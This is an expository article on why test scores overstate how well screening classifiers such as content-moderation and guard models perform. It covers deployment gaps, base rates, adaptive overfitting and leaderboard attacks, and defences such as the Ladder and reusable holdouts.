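# Benchmark overfitting in safety-critical text classifiers

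## What does a test score say about a screening classifier, and how can it mislead?

A screening classifier is a program that either flags a text or lets it pass. Social media companies use such programs to find hate speech and threats in posts, banks use them to find fraud in messages, and hospitals use them to find signs of illness in clinical notes. Companies that offer AI systems also use classifiers, called guard models, to screen users' prompts and the systems' replies. Developers and buyers usually judge all these programs by their scores on a public test set, which is a fixed collection of texts labeled with the right answers.

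The classifier often does worse in use than it did on the test. People tend to call this benchmark overfitting, but the name is slightly misleading. Strictly, overfitting means tuning a classifier until it suits the particular examples in the test, and that is only one of several possible causes.

### The basic measures

To build a filter that flags threatening messages, for example, developers gather thousands of messages, and human readers label each one as a threat or as harmless. The developers then split the messages into a training set and a test set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its outputs fit the readers' labels on the training set. The developers keep the test set out of training so that the filter's score on it can serve as an estimate of how well it will do on new messages.

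The filter assigns each message a number and flags the message if that number exceeds a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of real threats that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real threats. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one figure, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two.

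AUC is the probability that the filter gives a random threat a higher number than a random harmless message. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to random guessing and 1.0 to a perfect classifier (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). AUC is convenient for comparing classifiers because it requires no threshold, but it doesn't show how many errors the filter makes at the threshold its owners end up using.

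Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses, as Google's machine-learning course explains. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found no threshold at which automated hate-speech detection reached both high precision and high recall. Most of the false alarms were profane or aggressive posts that resembled hate speech but attacked no protected group.

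### What the score estimates

A test score is an average over the examples in one collection. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out when that average is a fair estimate of how a model would do on unlimited further examples of the same sort. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. These conditions don't cover messages from a different population, so a filter that scores 96% on a test meeting all three can still do badly on another platform.

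*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction among the evaluation failures described in 107 survey papers. It classes reused test sets and contaminated data as problems of internal validity, meaning that the measurement itself is faulty. External validity concerns whether progress on one dataset carries over to related problems.

The essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that models often rank in much the same order from one dataset to another, while their scores change even when the datasets are similar. The evidence comes mostly from image classification, so the pattern may not hold for text. If it does, a public test set can give a company some help in choosing between two threat filters, but it is much less useful for estimating how many threats the chosen filter will miss.

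### Splitting the deployment gap

The deployment gap is a classifier's score on the public test set minus its score on the texts it classifies in use. To investigate what causes the gap, which this single difference can't show, testers can score the same classifier on a series of test sets, starting with the public one and getting progressively closer to real use.

The scores below are invented. Each is an accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) on a sample in which half the messages are threats.

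| Messages in the test | Invented score | Points lost | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public test set | 96 | | |
| A fresh sample from the same source | 95 | 1 | Adaptive overfitting, leakage |
| Messages from other sources | 84 | 11 | Shortcuts, other distribution shift |
| Later messages from those sources | 80 | 4 | Drift |
| Messages after senders respond to the filter | 62 | 18 | Adversarial adaptation |

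The whole gap is 34 points, and the public test set gives no warning of any of it.

Adaptive overfitting is inflation of a test score that comes from choosing or adjusting models in response to earlier scores on the same test set. If developers try fifty versions and keep the one that scored best, part of its lead may be luck with those particular messages. Leakage also inflates the score, and happens when test examples, near-copies of them or information about them reach the training process. For example, if people copied the same threat around a forum, one copy may land in the training set and another in the test set. A correct answer on the test copy then reflects something closer to memory than to recognising a threat. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a version that is easier to overlook, in which researchers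 balance their data by duplicating the rarer examples before splitting it, so that copies end up on both sides. They use the word more broadly than is usual, and also apply it to a test set that misrepresents the population of interest. The narrower usage is close to the one in *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that relies on machine learning, which warns against using test-set information in training and against duplicates across datasets.

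The 11 points lost on other sources have to do with what the filter learned. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but not in the task itself. In a hypothetical case, the threats in the collection come from police files, the harmless messages come from a gardening forum, and the police software puts a timestamp in front of each threat. A filter that looks for timestamps would then do very well on the training set, the test set, and a fresh sample from the same two places.

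Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons changed places, its answers showed that it was relying on position, and once the researchers controlled for position it did no better than guessing. As long as every test picture follows the arrangement in the training data, a test score cannot show whether the network recognises shapes or positions, and more data of the same kind would not help.

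Distribution shift is the wider term for any difference between the texts in the test and the texts a filter screens in use. It can make a filter less accurate even if the filter has learned no shortcut. For example, teenagers on a gaming platform may threaten each other in words that the training set never contained. Researchers can look for such losses in accuracy by training on several datasets and testing on one they left out.

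Drift is distribution shift over time, as language, topics or definitions change. The usual random split into training and test sets hides drift because both sets contain messages from the same weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask that, when a model is meant to predict the future, no test example be older than the training data.

Adversarial adaptation also happens over time, but it is a response to the filter. People who want to avoid being flagged misspell words, switch to code or split a threat across several messages. Testing on messages from before the filter's launch cannot measure this adaptation, however recent the messages are. The 18-point drop in accuracy in the table understates the damage, because people who send harmless messages have little reason to change how they write. If the false-positive rate stays the same, an 18-point drop on a sample that is half harmful and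 half harmless means that recall has fallen by 36 points.

Splitting a gap in this way has a precedent in work on image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, compared an old test set S with a new one S′. Writing L for the error rate, and D and D′ for the populations behind the two sets, they had:

L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

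Here L(S) − L(D) is the effect of adapting the model to the old test set, L(D) − L(D′) is the effect of the change in population, and L(D′) − L(S′) is the effect of random sampling in the new test set. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applied the same equation to a text task.

The equation is exact but hard to use, because nobody can observe L(D) directly. Recht and colleagues concede that, with a single model, it is unclear how to tell adaptation to the test set from a change in population. They repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could and still found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce the original mix of images. So the one point that the invented filter loses on a fresh sample might be due to overfitting, a slightly harder sample, or chance. By their calculation, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy with 10,000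 examples is at most about one point either way. With only 1,000 messages in each sample, a drop from 96 to 95 would be well within chance.

The shares also depend on the order of the steps. If the testers had measured drift first, by scoring the filter on later messages from the original source, they might have got 88. Drift would then account for 7 points instead of 4, and the move to other sources for 8 instead of 11. The total is 15 either way. The split changes because the two causes can remove the same advantage. A filter that relies on one forum's slang loses that advantage on other forums and would also lose it over time, so the loss is counted under whichever step is measured first.

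*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives real figures for this problem, from AI chatbots that help people identify an illness. The chatbots were right in 95% of cases when doctors wrote the question, 83% when patients wrote it, and 64% when the exchange ran over several turns. In a trial where real users made the final decision, the figure was 34%. The authors say that the individual contributions to this drop depend on the path, and they treat the split as a rough ranking of which assumptions most need testing. That seems the right way to read any such split, including one for a threat filter.

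### Base rates

A filter's precision can also be lower in use than on a test set, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of screened texts that truly belong to the class being sought, and many test sets contain far more harmful texts than ordinary traffic does. The example below applies one filter, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, to two batches of 10,000 messages.

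| | Half are threats | 1% are threats |
|---|---|---|
| Threats in the batch | 5,000 | 100 |
| Threats that the filter flags | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless messages that it flags | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95% |

Precision collapses because harmless messages now outnumber threats 99 to 1, so even with a 5% false-positive rate, most flagged messages are harmless. Flagging a message multiplies the odds that it is a threat by recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 90/5 = 18. This raises even odds to 18 to 1, but it raises odds of 1 to 99 only to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. To restore the original precision at the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.05%.

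Accuracy meanwhile goes up, which is a good reason to distrust it here. Google's course points out that with 1% positives, a model that never flags anything scores 99%. AUC is unaffected by the change of mix because it compares a random threat with a random harmless message, regardless of how many there are of each.

The 1% is plausible. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky, and human readers judged 2.7% of them unsafe. It also used 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation had already labelled, and the readers judged 83.7% of those unsafe. Gemma 4, an openly available AI model, had a precision of 0.42 on the random posts and 0.87 on the labelled ones.

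The model's precision was higher on the labelled posts even though it wrongly flagged a much larger share of the safe ones. The published figures imply that it flagged between 2 and 3% of the safe posts in the random sample and roughly three quarters of those in the labelled sample, presumably because the latter were borderline cases. Precision on the labelled posts was high in large part because so few of them were safe. Recall also differed (0.67 against 0.97), so the base rate does not explain the whole difference.

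Low base rates also make recall hard to measure. Reviewers can check precision by reading only what the filter flagged, but to find what it missed they have to read a random sample of all messages. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) did both, and found a precision of 0.837 on posts the service had labelled and a recall of 0.222 on a random sample. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains about ten threats, so catching one more or one fewer changes the recall estimate by about ten percentage points.

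### What the errors cost

How much a misleading test score matters depends on the harm that misses and false alarms do, and in most screening work both are serious. If a hospital's classifier misses a note describing early signs of illness, the patient may go without treatment. If it flags healthy patients, they face needless tests and worry, and staff following up the alerts have less time for people who are ill. If a bank misses a scam, a customer loses money, perhaps for good, while a false alarm can block an honest customer's rent payment.

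Content moderation has the same problem, and its errors can affect the people it is supposed to protect. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, one model flagged a harmless statement in which the writer disclosed something about themselves. Another model allowed a statement that contained no slurs or profanity but said disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

At a base rate of 50%, the threat filter above raises one false alarm for every 18 threats it catches, but at 1% it raises five or six false alarms for every threat it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a flag sends the message to a human reader or deletes it and suspends the account.

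F1 doesn't show whether a filter's errors are mostly missed threats or false alarms, because it gives precision and recall equal weight. A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, and so does one with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The first misses four in ten threats, while the second misses one in ten, but four in ten of its flags are false alarms.

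## How does repeated tuning against one test set inflate the score?

Choosing or adjusting models by their earlier scores on a test set can inflate later scores on that same set. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen without a public leaderboard or any intent to cheat. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, gives the example of a company that checks each improvement to a system against one internal benchmark before deploying it.

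The inflation is small and easy to bound if the developers choose all their versions before seeing any score. It can be several times larger if they use earlier scores to design later versions.

### Choosing every version in advance

Suppose a developer writes k threat filters and only then tests them all on a random sample of n messages. Each filter has a true accuracy p, meaning its accuracy on unlimited messages from the same population, and a test accuracy p̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the probability that the two differ by more than some margin ε:

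Pr(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

The probability that at least one of the k filters is off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. Statisticians call this step the union bound, and it multiplies the right-hand side by k:

Pr(at least one of the k is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

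ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

So with probability at least 1 − δ, all k filters score within ε of their true accuracy. For 100 filters and δ = 0.05, ε is about 6.4 percentage points on a test of 1,000 messages and 2.9 points on a test of 5,000.

The margin grows slowly as more filters are tested because k is inside a logarithm. On 1,000 messages, it is 4.3 points for one filter and 8.0 points for 10,000. Picking the highest-scoring filter inflates its score, but within these limits. If 100 filters all guess at random on 1,000 messages, half of which are threats, the best will typically score about 54% although its true accuracy is 50%.

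### Building on earlier scores

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a filter that the developer chose without information about the test sample. Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* that the inequality stops applying once the developer chooses a filter based on earlier scores, because those scores carry information about the hidden labels.

In many competitions, the test messages are public and only their labels are secret. A developer could submit a set of answers, change the answer for one message, and resubmit. Whether the score rises or falls would show if that message is a threat. On a test of 1,000 messages, 1,001 submissions would reveal every label. A lookup table of those labels would score 100% on the test but could not classify any other message.

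Blum and Hardt describe a more efficient method, a majority vote. A developer might start with 100 filters that answer at random and test them on 1,000 messages, half of them threats. By chance, the filters' scores will differ from 50% by about 1.3 points on average. Whenever a filter scores below 50%, the developer reverses all its answers, which brings the average score of the 100 filters to about 51.3%. The developer then submits a new filter that flags a message if most of the 100 would flag it.

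Each of the 100 filters has a 51.3% chance of being right on any one test message, so the number of correct votes averages 51.3, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time, counting a tie as half right. On fresh messages, the filters' answers are unrelated to the labels, so the vote is right 50% of the time. The test score is 10 points too high, well above the 6.4-point limit that the union bound gives for 101 filters chosen in advance.

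When k is well below n, the inflation is about √(k/n)/π by the same calculation, so four times as many submissions double it. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, proves that the gap can grow in proportion to √(k/n). His code inverts the low-scoring submissions, as here. Blum and Hardt's version discards them, so the vote would score about 57% instead of 60%.

| Filters tested on 1,000 messages | Margin if chosen in advance (95% confidence) | Inflation from the majority vote |
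|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 7.0 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 29 points |

Rounding published scores would do little to prevent this. Blum and Hardt's result holds as long as the scores are accurate to within 1/√n for n test messages. That is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 messages, so scores rounded to whole percentages are precise enough for the attack.

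Counting every filter that the developer might have ended up with repairs the union bound. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observe that if everything an analyst has learned from the test set fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible choices for the next step. In the majority vote, the developer learns one bit about each filter, namely whether to invert it, so there are 2^100 possible final votes. Replacing k with 2^100 in the formula gives a valid limit of 19 points, and the real inflation of 10 points is within it. This substitution also shows where the square root comes from, since the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k.

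An ordinary way of building classifiers can inflate the test score. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. She then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

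For a threat filter, the attributes might be words, and the analyst would drop any word that failed to predict threats in both the training and holdout sets. Using the holdout once to choose the words and again to score the result is an error, even though the filtering looks like good practice. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation, which rotates the examples between training and testing, would not solve the problem if the analyst used it to check the correlations, because the final classifier would still be trained and validated on the same data.

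### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy limits how much a leaderboard reveals. A competition mostly needs to know how good the best entry is, so the organisers can withhold the exact scores of all the others. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with error rates (the share of wrong answers) and a step size η that the organisers choose:

1. Measure the new submission's error rate on the test set.
2. If it is lower than the displayed best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best.
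3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

If the step is 2 points and the best error rate displayed so far is 20%, a developer whose filter has an error rate of 19% still sees 20%. A filter with an error rate of 16.3% changes the display to 16%.

The leaderboard protects against overfitting because its displayed value can change only a few times. With a 2-point step, it can fall only about 50 times, even after a million submissions. A list of which submissions changed the display, along with the new values, records everything the leaderboard has revealed. For k submissions and a step size of η, this list takes roughly (1/η) log(k/η) bits, whereas showing full scores reveals at least one bit per submission. Blum and Hardt then apply the union bound to all the filters that could have resulted.

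A larger step reveals less about the test set but makes the displayed error rate coarser. With the best step size, the displayed rate is, with high probability, within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true error rate among the submissions so far. No method can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(log k/n), even for classifiers chosen in advance. The difference matters when test data are expensive, because, ignoring the logarithms, halving the gap takes eight times as many examples under the Ladder's guarantee but would take only four times as many if a method matched the lower bound.

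The guarantee is also very loose for test sets of ordinary size. With 100 submissions and 95% confidence, the formula in Blum and Hardt's theorem gives a margin of about 33 points on 1,000 examples and still about 7 points on 100,000, even with the best choice of step. The theorem does establish that the error grows slowly with the number of submissions, however cleverly the developers use the feedback.

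Blum and Hardt offer a version for practical use that calculates the step from the data. It displays a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the per-example differences in error between the new submission and the current best. This is roughly a one-sided significance test at the 0.15 level. They describe it as a heuristic because repeated, adaptive use breaks the test's assumptions.

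They tested this version of the Ladder against the majority-vote attack in a simulated competition with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. When the leaderboard disclosed every score in full, as is usual, the final vote scored much better on it than on the other 8,000 labels, where it did no better than chance. With the Ladder, the vote's leaderboard score stayed within the error they would expect from testing the same number of random submissions chosen in advance. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so a long series of k random submissions produces only about log k records, which leaves the attacker few filters to combine.

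Hardt (2017) describes an attacker who can get round this by already knowing the right answers for an easy part of the test set. By getting progressively more of these right, the attacker can make each random submission look like an improvement and so keep receiving feedback. Hardt therefore proposes the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise both to the comparison with the current best and to the score it displays. This improves the guaranteed error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), again ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes between five and six times as many examples instead of eight. Hardt also proves that no leaderboard can beat n^(−1/3) if its new records stay very close to the actual test scores, as the original Ladder's do.

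In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority vote. He calls that a small amount, which is true for a large test set. With 1,000 examples, though, it is 9.5 percentage points, which would hide most of the differences that developers care about.

The Ladder is weakest on small samples. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) studied a version of it with an adjustable significance test, because medical competitions often have few patients to test on. Their tasks were regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class, but information leaks in the same way.

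One simulation used 120 cases and 1,000 features, with the outcomes shuffled so that no feature had any real predictive value. The leaderboard scored models on about a third of the cases. The attacker first submitted 1,000 models with one feature each and noted which one last changed the displayed score. The attacker then kept that feature, submitted 999 models that each added one other feature, again noted the last one to change the score, and continued adding features this way. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed a mean squared error of about 0.4. The expected error on new data was about 1, the same as always predicting the average.

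The Ladder had withstood a simpler attack, in which the attacker ranked all the single features once and combined the top 30. The repeated attack succeeded because each time the leaderboard showed an improvement, the attacker learned of a feature that happened to fit its few cases. With about 40 cases, chance improvements are large, and among 1,000 candidates some will pass any lenient test. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found the same weakness when they shuffled the outcomes in data from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study, and a stricter significance level reduced it.

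Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose displaying an average over a few random resamples of the test cases, which makes it harder to tell when the score has changed. In the simulation, averaging over 10 resamples hid the changes fairly well, but averaging over 100 or 1,000 gave too precise a score to hide them. An attacker could still submit the same model many times and average out the noise, so they conclude that organisers of small competitions also need to limit submissions or reject duplicates. They think most participants would never behave like this attacker.

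### The reusable holdout

The Ladder gives no separate estimate for a filter that fails to set a record. Developers often want one, for example to find out whether a change that helped in training also helps on other messages. Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for such questions. The developer can do anything with the training set but can consult the holdout only through an algorithm, which they call Thresholdout. For a question about a filter's accuracy it works as follows:

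1. Compute the filter's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, to which the algorithm has added random noise, return the training accuracy.
3. If the difference is larger, return the holdout accuracy with fresh noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

For example, suppose a filter is 90% accurate on the training data and 89% accurate on the holdout. With a threshold of 4 points, the developer normally gets 90% back and learns only that the two figures are close. If the holdout accuracy is 75%, the developer gets a figure near 75%, and the budget shrinks by one. Most answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout, and the noise makes the rest less precise.

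The noise makes the procedure differentially private, meaning that replacing any single example would hardly change the probability of any given answer. The developer therefore learns almost nothing about individual holdout examples and can't fit a filter to their peculiarities. This protection survives a long series of questions, each depending on earlier answers, although it weakens as the answers accumulate.

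Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, all answers to m questions are within τ of the true values until the budget B runs out, provided that the holdout is large enough. Leaving out a small logarithmic factor, the required size is of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × √B

The fraction is the holdout size needed for m questions chosen in advance. The extra factor, √B, depends on how many times the developer's training results are misleading, not on how many questions the developer asks. A holdout of n examples can therefore support a number of questions exponential in n, as long as fewer than about n² results are misleading.

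As with the Ladder, the constants in the proof are impractically large. For 100 questions, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the formulas require more than five million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. In their simulation with 10,000 holdout examples, they used a lower threshold and a different kind of noise, settings that the theorem doesn't cover. The classifier that had appeared to be over 63% accurate no longer did, and the reported accuracy was a valid estimate to within their chosen threshold of four points. When they gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

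### Scores on several criteria

Blum and Hardt suggest the Ladder may also explain why reusing a test set sometimes does little harm. Developers who only check whether a new version is clearly better than the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this explanation weakens when a benchmark has several criteria. They consider a leaderboard where each user can weight the criteria differently and ask for the best score under those weights. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, they ask how large the test set must be to handle k submissions in the worst case. With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows as log k. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k, the required size grows as √k, the same rate as for answering k arbitrary adaptive questions. Going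 from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies log k by 1.5 and √k by 10.

The reason is that many more submissions can count as the best. Under a single error rate, each clear improvement uses up some of the distance to zero, so the number of improvements is limited. With two criteria, suppose three filters have these error rates:

| | Threats | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10% | 90% |
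| Filter B | 40% | 40% |
| Filter C | 90% | 10% |

If A comes first, B beats it by 40% to 50% under equal weights. C then beats both for a user who cares only about hate speech. Each can be a new best and justify releasing new scores, even though none of the three is better than another on both criteria. Allouah and Duchi prove that the longest possible series of such improvements can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Developers can learn a little more about the test set from each release. Hiding the scores doesn't remove the worst case, because the √k rate holds even if the leaderboard shows only the name of a nearly best model.

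This could matter for safety classifiers, whose developers often report separate results for hate speech, threats, self-harm, sexual content and other categories. For 1,000 submissions, log k is about 7, so the number of categories need not be large in principle. But the theorem does not specify the constant in front of log k, and it applies to users who can combine the categories in any proportions. If users compare classifiers on only one category at a time, the worst case reaches the √k scale only when there are about as many categories as submissions, and no moderation benchmark has close to that many.

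Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four benchmarks of general AI language models, each with five to ten criteria. They took two existing models and created thousands of combinations, each using a random rule to choose which model answered each question. After seeing the leaderboard's feedback, they built one final combination by majority vote. They scored everything on a reused part of the benchmark, then checked it on a part they had held back.

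They compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a submission's separate scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. A false winner is a final combination that beat all the genuine models on the reused part but not on the held-back part.

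| Benchmark | Score gap in points, multi-criteria | Score gap in points, single score | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

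The score gap is the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on the held-back part during an attack. Each entry is the 90th percentile over 250 trials, so nine trials in ten had a smaller gap. The averages of 8.36 and 4.14 points therefore describe bad cases rather than typical ones. The false-winner rates are shares of all 250 trials. No final combination ever came first on the held-back part.

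Requiring a clear margin before releasing feedback lowered the false-winner rate, but less when the feedback covered several criteria. On HELM Capabilities, with a margin of half a point, the rate was 66.8% with multi-criteria feedback and 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins reduced the rate further but could also hide real improvements.

These attacks used 2,048 random submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, and combined them purely to exploit the feedback. Developers trying to improve a model propose far fewer versions and have reasons for them, so Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. They say that to find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check whether the gains persist on fresh samples.

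## How much of this overfitting is found in practice?

On test sets with at least 10,000 examples from many independent sources, ordinary developers seem to inflate their accuracy by less than a percentage point. On a test set of a few hundred examples, 30 attempts can inflate it by one to three points. Both figures are far below the worst cases in the previous section, where someone tries to extract the hidden labels.

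### Public and private scores in 120 competitions

Most of the evidence comes from Kaggle, a website where companies and other organisations set prediction tasks as competitions. Kaggle normally splits the test examples at random into a public and a private part. It releases all the examples at once, without labels or any indication of which part each belongs to. Participants submit answers for the whole set but see only their score on the public part until the competition ends. The participant with the best score on the private part wins.

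*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) uses this arrangement to measure overfitting. Participants can't adapt to the private part because they get no feedback on it, and the random split means that both parts come from the same population. The public score minus the private score therefore measures adaptive overfitting plus chance, with no distribution shift. The paper compares the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 were scored by accuracy and 40 by AUC.

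In 33 of the 34 accuracy competitions, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. If participants had been overfitting heavily, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising. Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score, which participants had presumably tuned the most. In two of the four busiest competitions, these submissions showed a noticeable gap of about one point between public and private scores. The public score was higher in one, a contest to predict insurance purchases. In the other, a speech-recognition contest, the private score was higher, even though participants had made 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public examples. An attacker could have used that many submissions to learn a large share of the public labels.

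To see how much of a gap is due to chance, Roelofs and colleagues used a null model, which describes what would happen without any overfitting. They took a submission's total number of mistakes, imagined splitting the test set at random into parts of the real sizes, and calculated how often the gap would be at least as large as the observed one. For a submission with overall accuracy a, the standard deviation of the gap is about

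√(a(1 − a)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two parts. In the insurance contest, accuracy was around 55% and the parts had 59,657 and 139,199 examples, which gives 0.24 points. A one-point gap is about four standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but it is still only one point.

Three of the four busiest competitions had more improbable gaps than the null model predicts. These gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as mild overfitting would produce. However, the null model gives each submission its own random split, whereas all real submissions share one. If a thousand teams submit similar models, an unusual split can therefore make all their gaps improbable at once. Some smaller competitions matched the null model closely.

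In 29 of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average gap between public and private scores across all submissions was within two points in either direction, and the gaps did not tend to favour the public score. The other five all had flawed tests. In one, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. One had a public set of only 90 examples, and two had private sets of only 100 and 209. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people.

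A test set from seven people is effectively small because recordings from the same person tend to be easy or hard together. In survey statistics, a standard formula is that n examples in equal groups of m are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within a group. With 4,000 examples from seven people, even a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about 70 independent examples.

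Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. Their evidence is weaker for the 86 competitions with other measures, because Kaggle published only overall scores for these, so the researchers could not calculate how much variation to expect from chance. Kaggle competitions may also be less prone to overfitting than other settings, because participants know that private examples will decide the prize and so have good reason not to trust the public score too much. A company whose customers look only at a public test set has less reason to avoid overfitting to it.

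*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a later analysis that is not peer-reviewed, need not contradict these results. It puts the average difference between public and private scores at 5–10% of the range of public scores in each competition, which would be two to four percentage points if accuracies ran from 50% to 90%. It also counts differences in both directions, so chance alone would produce a figure above zero.

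### New test sets for old benchmarks

Unlike Kaggle competitions, the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have no closing date, and researchers had been tuning models on them for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

The models stayed in nearly the same order, however, and the better ones lost less. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times its old accuracy minus 72.7 points. Two models that scored 85% and 95% on the old test would score about 71% and 88% on the new one, so the gap would grow from 10 points to 17. If the better model led because it was tuned to the old test set, the gap should have shrunk. On ImageNet, the multiplier was 1.11.

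This argument assumes that later models had adapted more to the test set than earlier ones. If all of them had overfitted equally, their scores would drop together and the order would not change. But Fisher vectors, a method that predates the neural networks at the top of the ranking, lost 11 points on ImageNet, about as much as the best network. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting is unlikely to explain the drop.

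This is only partly reassuring for someone buying a classifier. Better models still scored higher on the test sets after a decade of reuse, but accuracy on the ImageNet test set was more than ten points higher than on new images that researchers had collected in nearly the same way.

### Why reuse does so little harm

One proposed explanation is that submitted models are very alike. The union bound treats each new filter as a separate chance to score well by luck. If two filters make nearly the same mistakes, luck helps them on the same messages, so testing the second adds little risk. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

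They calculate that this similarity allows about four times as many models on the same test set for the same margin of error. But the margin depends only on the logarithm of the number of models. The ordinary union bound already allows about 257,000 models on 50,000 images with a margin of one percentage point, and at that scale, dividing the number of models by four narrows the margin by only about 4%.

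Similarity between models could help much more when submissions are adaptive. Mania and colleagues prove that k adaptive submissions can carry roughly the same risk of overfitting as √k submissions if all the models a developer might have tried fall into few enough groups of very similar models. However, the fourfold gain they measured is for models chosen in advance, and they leave open whether models outside image classification are as similar. Text classifiers may well be as similar, since many developers start from the same few pretrained language models.

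Another explanation is that successful models can be described in few bits, which, by Dwork and colleagues' argument, limits how closely they can fit the test set. But it is hard to decide how many bits it takes to describe a neural network. Counting the bits in its parameters gives a number far too large for a useful limit.

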